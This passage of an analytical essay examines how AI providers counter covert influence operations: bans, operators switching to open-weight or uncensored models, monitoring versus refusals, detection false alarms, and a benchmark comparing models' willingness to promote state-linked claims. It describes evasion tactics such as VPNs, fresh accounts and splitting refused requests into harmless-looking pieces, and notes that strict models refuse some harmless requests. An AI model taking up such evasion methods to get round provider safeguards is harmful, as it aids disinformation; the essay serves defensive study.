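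The operators went back to the provider that had banned them. They had ChatGPT turn long Russian texts into short video scripts, translate the scripts into French, and write descriptions and hashtags to help people find the videos. For the most elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT turn each piece into instructions for a video generator. The resulting videos apparently came from other companies' tools, but OpenAI couldn't establish which ones. The operators kept using ChatGPT for the text, so they may have wanted the other tools for their video features rather than to get around the ban.

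Exposure did seem to change the operators' use of AI-generated images. The original operation had used an unusual number of them, while the new accounts concentrated on text. VIGINUM, a French government agency, also observed that the use of such images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. The operators may have feared that the images would give them away, or they may have decided that video worked better.

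The audience figures don't show whether the ban hurt the operation. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and no post had more than four retweets. The YouTube channel did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared or cited them more widely. OpenAI also lowered the operation's rating from Category Three to Category Two on the Breakout Scale, but mainly to correct its first assessment, so the change is weak evidence that the ban worked. The original rating had relied on apparent partnerships with British websites, and later research suggested that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites without permission.

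The second case is the influence service, exposed by Anthropic in 2025, that used Claude to run more than 100 personas. OpenAI's October 2025 report linked the service to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. If OpenAI is right, losing ChatGPT didn't prevent the operator from building a fairly sophisticated system with a competitor's model.

OpenAI says Anthropic's published report enabled it to make the connection, but it doesn't set out the evidence or say when the operator began using Claude. He may have switched to Claude after the ban or used both models all along. OpenAI has increasingly found operators who use several models at once, and a ban disrupts such an operator less because he already knows how to use the others.

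### CopyCop's private models

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news websites. The security company Recorded Future reports in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network set up roughly 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025. The company believes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

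Recorded Future also considers it very likely that the network writes its articles with open-weight models on its own servers. The evidence comes from several places:

- An article from February 2025 still contained a message from the model, which gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge.
- A server linked to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a program that people often use to chat with privately run models.
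- In an interview on French television, Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally.
- At a round table in Moscow, he complained about the "bias" of Western models and mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama.

Together, these make a strong case that Dougan had private models. Which models he used is less certain. Recorded Future names two uncensored versions of Llama 3 as likely candidates, partly because their knowledge ends at about the right time, but the cutoff date a model gives is often wrong. Anyone could already download both versions, so Dougan didn't have to remove the refusals himself. He did ask the Russian news agency TASS for articles to use in training models further.

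Of these cases, CopyCop comes closest to showing that the behaviour of hosted models pushed an operator towards a substitute. But Dougan complained about the models' slant and didn't mention a ban. His solution also took money and skill that a small consultancy might lack. The US Treasury and *The Washington Post* have reported that the GRU paid for his servers.

The private models also reduced the quality of the content. Some published articles contained the model's requests for clarification, apparently because it had failed to return text in the format the website's software needed. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals may also make it worse at following instructions. That may be true, but the messages reached readers because nobody checked the articles. A few lines of code could have held back any article in the wrong format, and newer small models make fewer such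 mistakes.

Despite these errors, CopyCop reached more people than most of the operations that providers have banned. Recorded Future found that its stories routinely reached Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale and had reached Category Five in the past. The machine-written articles, which a better model would have improved, probably contributed little to that reach. When Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* described the network in 2024, CopyCop was already using AI to copy and slant articles from real news outlets. Such articles make a fake newspaper look active until the operators need it to publish an invented scandal, which friendly influencers then spread. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried one of these original stories or attracted any mention on social media.

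### What the GoLaxy papers show

GoLaxy is a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained some of its internal papers and released them in an online archive, Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the papers show that GoLaxy used tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model to create personas that adapt their messages to particular audiences.

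Accounts differ on how far GoLaxy had got. In a Salt Lake Tribune opinion article (2025), the Vanderbilt researchers wrote that the company was "already undertaking such operations". Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, also describe the personas as part of a working system that first builds profiles of its targets from social media data. Ohlberg is more cautious, reporting that the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage and didn't yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns, and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. Most Chinese systems of this kind still depended on human staff.

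The cautious reading fits the published evidence better, because a company's papers can describe products it hopes to sell as well as work it has done. Either way, GoLaxy's case shows that a company can plan a persona system around a Chinese model from the beginning, so OpenAI and Anthropic never have an account to ban. It isn't an example of switching, because nothing in these accounts suggests that GoLaxy lost access to an American model.

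### Does any stage need the best model?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days had passed since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model on an index designed to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Its score was 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model is released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

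Other methods give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public tests. If so, the private tests are a better guide to how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

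Even a ten-month gap matters little for most of an operation. CopyCop probably used 8-billion-parameter models from 2024. Models that are now obsolete could already write comments, biographies and weekly reports, and translate between major languages. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly choose open models for repetitive automated tasks, and much of an influence operation consists of such tasks.

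The gap between closed and open models could matter for a system that runs many personas by itself for months, remembers what each has said and changes its plans when a platform removes some of them. In spring 2026, even Claude Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction to do this. If a new closed model becomes the first to do it well, its provider's refusals might keep the ability from operators for three to ten months. That delay could protect one election, but it would do little to hinder a state service that plans years ahead and can afford the hardware for the largest open models.

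Less common languages may be another exception. A model can score well overall and still write poor Lithuanian or Swahili, and an operator who doesn't speak the language can't correct the mistakes. CopyCop published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025, but Recorded Future didn't assess how natural the articles sounded to native readers.

### Why some operators still choose American models

Both of the groups that OpenAI banned in June 2026 used ChatGPT from China, even though they could reach it only through a VPN and using it might expose them. Good substitutes would give them little reason to do this, and OpenAI said it couldn't determine why they did.

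According to OpenAI, the Chinese user who reported on the Takaichi campaign wrote in updates that the wider organisation ran open-weight models on its own machines for monitoring, profiling, translation, content and internal documents. Yet the user asked ChatGPT to polish internal documents, which gave an American company a detailed description of the organisation's methods.

No source establishes the reason, so these explanations are guesses. One is that American models write better in foreign languages. The "Tech and Tariffs" group wanted text in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and Ohlberg's account of the shortage of skilled linguists suggests that help with languages is valuable. But this wouldn't explain the polished status reports, which were presumably in Chinese.

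Convenience may matter more than whether a suitable open model exists. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team could get text, pictures and code from one service. A local server might offer only a text model, and somebody would have to maintain it. An open model may be little help to an employee with a deadline if nobody has set it up on his computer.

Operators may also lack discipline. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the accounts it had linked to Chinese government bodies appeared to be run by individuals rather than by institutions that had adopted ChatGPT. An organisation may therefore have a secure tool while some of its staff prefer to use their own. A ban probably does little harm to such people, so they have no strong reason to change their habits.

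The June cases can't show what proportion of operators switch, because OpenAI has no view of those who run Qwen or DeepSeek privately.

Still, these operators wanted ChatGPT enough to evade a block and risk discovery, so a ban presumably took something useful from them. How much they lost depends on what they did next, and platforms could help to measure this by checking whether an operation's posts became fewer, slower or clumsier after an AI provider banned its accounts.

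### Coming back after a takedown

Operators can recover more easily from an AI provider's ban than from a social media platform's. If they kept their prompts, a new ChatGPT account immediately works as well as the old one, whereas a new social media account starts with no followers or history.

Operators can reduce that loss by preparing for it. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team's Facebook plan, for example, included backup accounts. From March 2025, CopyCop placed copies of some French websites under the addresses of others, so a story could stay online after a host or registrar removed the original site. It also registered groups of French sites with at least 43 disposable email addresses.

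Such shortcuts can help investigators. Most of the 35 sites aimed at Americans used a service that hides a site's location, but all of them appeared to share one server. Recorded Future could so treat them as one network. "Stop News" likewise revived fake news outlets that OpenAI had already exposed. New names would have been harder to recognise, but the operators would have lost whatever reputation the old ones had.

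Even sanctions, a stronger measure than a ban, can fail to end an operation. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that works on Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) examines 73 leaked files from the agency, the latest from April 2026. The files describe plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and false think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. They don't prove that the agency built all of this or that anyone read it, but the agency clearly still had staff and ambitions.

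### What could make switching more expensive

Providers could share leads so that an operator banned by one company is caught sooner at the next. Hypothetically, if four providers each took three months to notice an operator, he could get a year of hosted service by moving from one to another. If they shared leads, the second provider might find him within days. Practice may be far from this. In the "A2Z" case, OpenAI describes making a link through a published report, after both companies had acted.

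The most useful leads are details that an operator is reluctant to change. A VPN address may be different tomorrow, but the name "Newstop Africa" stayed the same after the first exposure of "Stop News". Any provider that knew the name could have looked for requests to promote the site. It would also have found journalists and researchers asking about the site, so a match should lead to an investigation, not an automatic ban. Otherwise, one company's mistake could cut an honest customer off from several services. Searching conversations for shared names also intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

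OpenAI reports that exchanging information with Meta about scammers contributed to further investigations and enforcement. This is encouraging, but it concerns fraud rather than influence operations, and OpenAI doesn't say how much it slowed the scammers' recovery. Sharing also reaches only the providers that take part. In Musser's cost model, the price of the best remaining substitute limits how much any monitoring can add to an operator's costs, and operators could still run an open-weight model on a private machine even if every hosted service cooperated perfectly.

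Identity checks would make it harder to open a second account after a ban. Current country blocks are a weak check, since operators in China and Russia get past them with VPNs. Requiring phone verification by text message would add only cents per account at SIM farm prices. Requiring a passport and a matching payment card would be a real obstacle, because operators would have to use their own names or pay someone to lend an identity, and that person could later expose them.

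But the consultancy hired to stop the container terminal is a registered company, so it would still pass. Strict checks would also cause difficulties for dissidents and people without documents, as they do on social networks. A provider could limit the harm by asking for documents only when an account's activity looks suspicious.

Developers of open-weight models could build in safeguards before release, as Moonshot did for hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. This goes further than training a model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals still won't get the full skill.

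The method transfers poorly to influence operations. Writing exploits is a fairly distinct skill, while an influence operation relies on ordinary writing, translation and conversation. A model without those abilities would also be useless for legitimate work such as writing fiction. Developers could still train their open models to refuse clear cases, such as false voting dates, which would stop people who lack the skill or patience to alter the model. But they can't change copies already in circulation, so CopyCop's operators could keep using theirs of Llama 3 even if every future model had perfect safeguards.

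## What does watching accounts catch that refusals miss?

Influence operations produce a lot of ordinary paperwork, such as pay scales, hiring notes and progress reports for a superior or client. A model has little reason to refuse to help with it, and a refusal would barely hinder the operator, who can write a report in any word processor. But a progress report often names a campaign's targets, accounts and purpose, which a request for a single comment doesn't. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that had used ChatGPT mainly to write such reports.

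### The "Dark Clark" reports

OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a persona its operators used to hire people in Latin America. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian and connected through VPNs. Much of their activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mostly used the model to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content.

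The operators ran the Social Research Center under Clark's name and presented it as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that they hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, and its staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

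According to Johnson, some of the reports discussed wage scales and decisions to hire and fire, so OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the centre. An ordinary employee or outside observer would have had little reason to write about those things.

Refusing to write propaganda would barely have affected this operation. The centre's own researchers wrote most of its articles, and polishing a report for a boss breaks no obvious rule. The exception is a smaller set of requests for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of these fakes circulated online. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group spread a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said that the government would soon declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. A model should refuse to write a script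 like that for anyone if the request makes the forgery clear. But a person can write one in a few minutes, and the refusal would have left the centre and its paid staff in place.

### Checking what the operators claimed

The operators took credit for some events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI looked for traces of their claims in public sources.

The most successful hoax took place in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority. They said they told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and that some schools complied and sent back photographs. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) points to a Peruvian outlet that reported one such event. A Polish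 news story about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

That response led OpenAI to place "Dark Clark" in Category Five on the Breakout Scale, higher than any other operation it had disrupted. Among the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

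The press coverage confirms that a school held an event, but the link to Russia depends heavily on the operators' own account. Timing could help test that account. If the operators described the event before any newspaper did, they must have had inside knowledge, but if they wrote afterwards, they could have been claiming another group's work.

The operators may have taken credit for another group's work in Argentina. They claimed to be behind a fabricated story about President Javier Milei buying Cartier collars for his dogs, which others had already linked to Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, which could mean that they belonged to it or that they were reading about a rival. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations.

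Other operators have used ChatGPT for office work. The Iranian team behind "Bogus Bylines" drafted internal reports, and OpenAI used the Takaichi status reports to trace a campaign that its model had refused to plan. One person promoting the International Burke Institute repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of a group of Telegram channels' activity. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had wanted a shortcut, as many AI users do, and that it had helped get them caught.

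These cases can't show how often paperwork exposes an operation, because a manager who keeps his reports in a private spreadsheet never comes to OpenAI's attention.

### Requests in the "gray zone"

In October 2025, OpenAI described a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating text, modifying code or creating a website. A meaningful share of the abuse it finds falls into this zone. OpenAI therefore focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

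One of its cases, "Nine—emdash Line", involved a small network that probably originated in China. The users asked for common Tibetan names, niche blogs and forums, and advice on starting a TikTok challenge. Such requests can be innocent, since a novelist might need names and a musician might want to start a challenge. But the same network also requested large sets of Cantonese comments attacking Hong Kong's pro-democracy figures. One user then generated a reply praising those figures, and two different X accounts posted the criticism and the reply. Writing both sides of an argument can be legitimate, as in teaching debate, but teachers don't usually publish the two sides as a conversation between strangers.

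An investigator can connect the names, the comments and the staged reply even if they come from separate conversations. OpenAI had also seen other operators ask for names and then use them for fake accounts, which gave it more reason to examine an otherwise ordinary request.

Refusals can push users toward more ambiguous requests. When ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. An influence operator can split up a campaign in the same way, and then only a review of the whole account is likely to reveal what the pieces were for.

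### How investigators find an operator

Many investigations build on somebody else's discovery. In 2024, OpenAI said that years of detailed reporting by platforms and independent researchers had helped make its work against influence operations possible. A platform might pass on a suspicious post so that the provider can search for the account that generated it. Payment records would be even better leads, because a provider can trace an invoice directly to an account. Lautman describes a July 2026 investigation by the research group INPACT, which found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions that Politology had paid for. The investigation didn't establish a connection with "Dark Clark".

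Investigators then look for several kinds of evidence, each of which can have an innocent explanation. The last two examples come from hacking cases, but the same methods apply to influence operations.

| Signal | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The language of the prompts doesn't fit the public identity | Users promoting the Burke Institute wrote in Russian and asked for English posts with no trace of Russian | An emigrant wants to write like a native speaker |
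| The user conceals a location | "Dark Clark" operators used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from Russia | A dissident uses a VPN for safety |
| The model's text appears in public posts | X and Instagram accounts posted comments from "Nine—emdash Line" | A press office publishes drafts under its own name |
| Several accounts follow the same routine | Korean-speaking users worked in narrow time windows, with a separate task for each account | Colleagues divide up a project |
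| An account matches outside reporting | A phishing group reportedly sent messages from the email address it had used to register with ChatGPT | A criminal has stolen somebody's address |

A match between the model's output and public posts is often the most useful evidence, because the provider can compare the user's request with the identity used to post the text. One short comment could match by chance, but the "Fish Food" batch was much harder to explain innocently because six tweets from a single prompt appeared on six different X accounts.

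Shared targets are weaker evidence, because several Chinese groups could have reasons to attack the same critic without working together. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) noted that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had also targeted Li Ying, the dissident whom the "Data Center Bandwagon" team wanted to insult. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI had somewhat stronger evidence, because interactions between X accounts suggested a connection to a broader network that was trying to discredit the company.

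By following a small lead, a provider can uncover activity that never passed through its model. OpenAI began its Burke Institute investigation with AI-generated social media posts. These led it to the institute's website, where the articles and reports hadn't come from ChatGPT. If the model had refused to write the posts, OpenAI would have had less evidence to follow.

### Why most alarms are false

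Operators are rare among a provider's users, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a million accounts and operators run 100 of them. Its detector flags 90% of the operators' accounts and 0.1% of the rest. That makes 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of the flags are right.

| Detector | Operators flagged | Honest users flagged | Flags that are right |
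|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching every operator hardly increases the share of flags that are correct, but cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its original level makes nearly half of them correct. The rarity of operators matters just as much. If only ten of the million accounts belonged to operators, less than 1% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

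A provider that banned every flagged account would therefore lose about 11 honest customers for each operator it removed, so it needs people to check the flags. At 20 minutes each, 1,090 flags would take about 363 hours, or nine weeks for one full-time reviewer. Summaries like those Sumers and colleagues developed could save some of that time, because the reviewer wouldn't need to open every original conversation.

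Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognised 95% of the flagged operators but mistook 2% of the flagged honest users for operators, the provider would ban about 86 operators and 20 honest users. Nearly a fifth of the bans would still be wrong, which is a good reason to let people appeal.

False alarms will fall more heavily on people who study propaganda, translate it or try to debunk it, because they give a model much the same text as the people who spread it. The same can happen with fraud. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them, so a detector that reacted only to the text of a scam could flag more potential victims than criminals.

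In the invented example, reviewers would look into the private conversations of about 1,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Some would have asked about an illness, a divorce or a dispute with their employer. Searching for an operation's paperwork makes this intrusion worse, because small charities and businesses also write about pay and hiring. A provider's software has to process their ordinary reports to notice the unusual ones.

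If a researcher at the Social Research Center had innocently used ChatGPT to edit an article, monitoring might have connected that account to the operators through the centre's name and documents. The connection would have been real, but the researcher would have been a victim of the deception. OpenAI shared information on both "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" with the relevant authorities, so mistaking such a person for an operator could have much worse consequences than the loss of a ChatGPT account.

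Providers can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers a summary first, hiding names until a reviewer finds good evidence, and recording who opened which conversation. They can also delete the notes on users they have cleared. But investigators sometimes recognise an operation only months later, when a second account turns up, and the deleted notes might have helped them.

### Refusing at once or watching longer

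A provider that suspects an account can act immediately or keep collecting evidence. Suppose it notices an employee of the container terminal consultancy asking for 20 comments a day. If it closes the account at once, it prevents the next comment but learns nothing more, and the consultancy knows that somebody has noticed. If it watches for two weeks, the model may write another 280 comments. But the employee might also ask for help with a Friday report that contains the fake newspaper's address and the names of all sixty personas. With those details, a platform could remove the whole network.

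Watching an account is more useful when its requests do little harm and are likely to reveal something new. Requests for help with reports are the clearest example, since the operator gets a tidier document while the investigator may learn the names of a dozen accounts. A single false voting date or forged emergency announcement could hurt people within hours, so the model should refuse these requests at once, even if that alerts the operator.

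How long a provider should watch also depends on the deadline. Watching for two weeks makes sense a year before the referendum but not ten days before it, when the comments could influence voters before anyone acted. Each extra week also tends to produce less new information. Once new conversations stop revealing further accounts or websites, the provider has little reason to keep helping the operation.

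The model can refuse a request while investigators keep watching the account, so a provider doesn't always have to choose between the two. The refused request is also evidence, and it may be more explicit than anything the user writes later. This worked in the Takaichi case only because the user came back to the same account. A more careful operator would have opened a new account or taken the report to another model.

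The provider could also let the conversation continue but quietly make the answers worse. That would avoid alerting the operator, but if only 8% of flags are right, most people getting the worse answers would be honest customers. They would have no refusal to complain about and might rely on what they were told.

Operators' reports don't show how long a provider watched the operators. The hoax in Peru took place in May and OpenAI announced the bans in October, but the operators could have written about the events of May months later. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these dates whether OpenAI acted too early or let the operators get too much help.

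### What a ban and public exposure achieve

An operation's social media accounts can stay active after an AI provider bans it. Journalists at Philstar, a Philippine news site, independently discovered part of "Nine—emdash Line" in August 2025, and OpenAI confirmed that this part had kept operating after it banned the ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI didn't publish its own findings until October, so the case is evidence of what a ban does without publicity from the provider. X suspended many of the social media accounts, which probably did more to stop the posts than the ChatGPT ban did.

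Public exposure can reach people a ban doesn't affect. In the "Bogus Bylines" case, NPR reported that *Middle East Monitor* had taken down the fake authors' pages, but a persona's posts on *Daily Kos* were still up when NPR published its story.

Exposure might especially damage a front like the Social Research Center, because it relied on staff who didn't know who they were working for. Some may quit once they find out, and the operators would have to recruit and train replacements under a new name, which would take far longer than opening another ChatGPT account.

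But an organisation can also deny everything and carry on. After OpenAI exposed the campaign that promoted the Burke Institute, the institute issued an angry statement about the press coverage. Its website continued to claim UNICEF as a partner, and the statement didn't address UNICEF's denial. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* found the site still online and publishing. Readers who follow a link from Telegram may never see the warning they could now find by looking up the institute.

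Operators may respond to exposure by changing their methods instead of stopping. "Stop News" did this when it cut back on AI-generated images. After months of online discussion about em dashes as a sign of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out. Coverage of "Dark Clark" may lead managers to write their reports elsewhere, and OpenAI would then lose one of its best sources of evidence.

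A provider can protect its methods by naming websites and personas without explaining how it connected them, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the accusation. This matters when the accused organisation says it is legitimate. OpenAI's reports usually include some prompts, posts and screenshots, so readers can check part of the argument but can't see the account records behind it.

In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that every operation it disrupts helps it refine its defences. This is plausible, since a new account may repeat an old one's wording or routine, but figures on how much faster OpenAI now finds such accounts would make the claim more convincing.

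No published comparison separates the effect of banning an operation's accounts from the effect of publicizing the operation. A provider could make one possible by banning the accounts several weeks before publishing its findings, while a platform counted the operation's posts in each period. A drop in posts right after the ban would suggest that the team had depended on the model. If posts dropped only after publication, editors, platforms or the operation's own staff probably did more than the ban to stop it.

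## Which safeguards should come first?

A provider has a limited number of engineers and investigators, so it has to choose between stricter refusals, closer monitoring and more help for platforms. Goldstein and colleagues propose four criteria for judging any such measure:

- Technical feasibility: can anyone build it with existing technology?
- Social feasibility: can one organisation act alone, does it have a reason to, and does the law allow it?
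- Downside risk: could the measure lead to censorship, become a political weapon, or favour some languages and viewpoints over others?
- Impact: how far would it reduce the threat?

The criteria often conflict. Removing all AI-written text from the internet would end AI-written propaganda, but nobody can do it. Warning people about such text is easy but achieves little. Goldstein and colleagues rate each measure on all four criteria but do not rank the measures, leaving whoever would carry them out to weigh the criteria.

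Goldstein and colleagues judge limits on access to models most harshly on social feasibility. A provider could ask customers to declare their purpose, serve only trusted institutions, cap the number of outputs or review unusually heavy users. None of this is technically difficult. But each provider has a commercial reason to be less strict than its rivals, and operators can move to the least strict one. The researchers call this a "classic collective action problem". They still see some value in the limits as long as closed models are clearly better than open ones.

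### Limits on models or action against accounts

The EEAS's "FIMI Deterrence Playbook" (2026) would target the organisation behind an operation, the accounts and websites it uses, and the content it spreads. It would use sanctions, police work, platform regulation, and efforts to make the public harder to fool. Sanctions, for example, can freeze a contractor's money or stop companies from hosting its websites. Its chart of who should act lists prosecutors, regulators, platforms and service providers, but gives AI developers no role of their own.

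The EEAS's figures partly support that choice. The EEAS found AI-related techniques in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, up from 41 incidents the year before. Perfect safeguards on every model would not have affected the other 73%, unless those operators used AI without leaving a trace. Enforcement against accounts can also work on a much larger scale than refusals. In 2025, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network responsible for 49 million fake accounts, and TikTok acted against more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts that were active during Moldova's elections. But these figures don't show how many readers the operations lost, and the Social Design Agency was still planning campaigns in 2026 despite sanctions.

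Of the two main providers that publish cases, Anthropic emphasises early detection, while OpenAI put more weight on distribution in its February 2026 report. OpenAI cited the large followings in the "Fish Food" case and the targeted advertising behind a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. The two positions are compatible because finding an operation and keeping it from spreading are separate tasks.

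### What stricter refusals could achieve

Refusals matter more in *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tests 17 models on claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. Each week, the benchmark's software collects about a million articles and posts, picks out claims that would do harm if many people believed them, and drops those that a fact-check rates as true. It then samples 50 of the rest. For each claim, every model receives four prompts requesting material that promotes it, ranging from a bare request for a post to one that casts the model as a news influencer. None of the prompts mentions disinformation. A judge model then decides whether each answer kept the claim or made it worse, and it agreed with human reviewers 92.3% of the time.

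The researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Promoted the state-linked claim | Promoted the harmless claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% |
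| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% |

One provider's strictness doesn't limit the supply of propaganda, because an operator turned away by Claude could use Ministral, an open-weight model that often adds invented details. The strictest models also failed to promote more than a quarter of the harmless claims. That figure somewhat overstates the harm from strictness, because Haiku often wrote the post but added advice about journalism, which the judge counted as weakening the claim.

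The trade-off isn't fixed. GPT-5.4 Mini held back on two thirds of the state-linked claims but only 4% of the harmless ones. A model can also write a post but leave out its most harmful parts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in 35% of its answers.

Quelle and colleagues test models only in English, and they measure willingness to help rather than whether an operation succeeds. Some of the claims were misleading or unverifiable rather than false, and honest people may also want to argue for those.

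### A way to score the stages

None of these proposals tells a provider where to begin. To find out, it can score each of the seven stages from 0 to 3 on five questions:

1. How much does the provider's model help the operator, compared with having no AI?
2. How much of that help could the operator get from the best substitute?
3. What share of the requests that reach the provider would a safeguard block or detect?
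4. How much would the provider learn by keeping the operator in view?
5. How much would the safeguard harm honest users?

Subtracting the second score from the first gives the uplift. The provider can then calculate the value of each safeguard:

refusals = share refused × uplift − harm

monitoring = share detected × (uplift or learning, whichever is larger) − harm

As in the friction formulas, a safeguard only affects the requests it catches. The monitoring formula uses the larger of the uplift and learning scores because the provider must choose between banning the operator at once, which removes the uplift, and watching longer to learn more. The provider should watch first when the learning score is higher.

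The scores below are judgements based on the published cases. "Refusals" means refusals broad enough to turn down some requests that could be honest. The scores exclude requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as a request for a false voting date.

| Stage | Share refused | Share detected | Harm: refusals | Harm: monitoring | Evidence behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and research | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | ChatGPT refused the Takaichi plan, but most planning requests look like ordinary research |
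| Accounts and personas | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Software testers also need login code; few honest users need dashboards for 1,000 fake accounts |
| Content production | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A single comment looks innocent; six "Fish Food" tweets from one prompt did not |
| Placement and reach | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | The "Bogus Bylines" team wanted the same help with pitches as honest freelancers |
| Interaction with the audience | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Automated personas need constant requests that include their instructions |
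| Management and reporting | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | "Dark Clark" exposed itself through reports on pay and hiring, which charities also write |
| Recovery after a takedown | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | "Stop News" kept its old names, but a new account may give little away |

Planning scores low partly because much of it happens outside the model. In the Central African Republic operation, Anthropic concluded from reused templates that the operator had done most of the planning before prompting Claude. The Kenyan operator had also chosen his political messages in advance.

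### Three invented operators

The first operator is a state service with several hundred staff and its own private models. The second is the consultancy hired to stop the container terminal, which employs a programmer and also has ordinary clients. The third is a group of three friends who want to discredit their mayor and cannot write code or install a model.

In the next table, each uplift is the help from the hosted model minus the help from the best substitute.

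| Stage | State service: uplift | State service: learning | Consultancy: uplift | Consultancy: learning | Small group: uplift | Small group: learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and research | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Accounts and personas | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Content production | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
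| Placement and reach | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Interaction with the audience | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Management and reporting | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Recovery after a takedown | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

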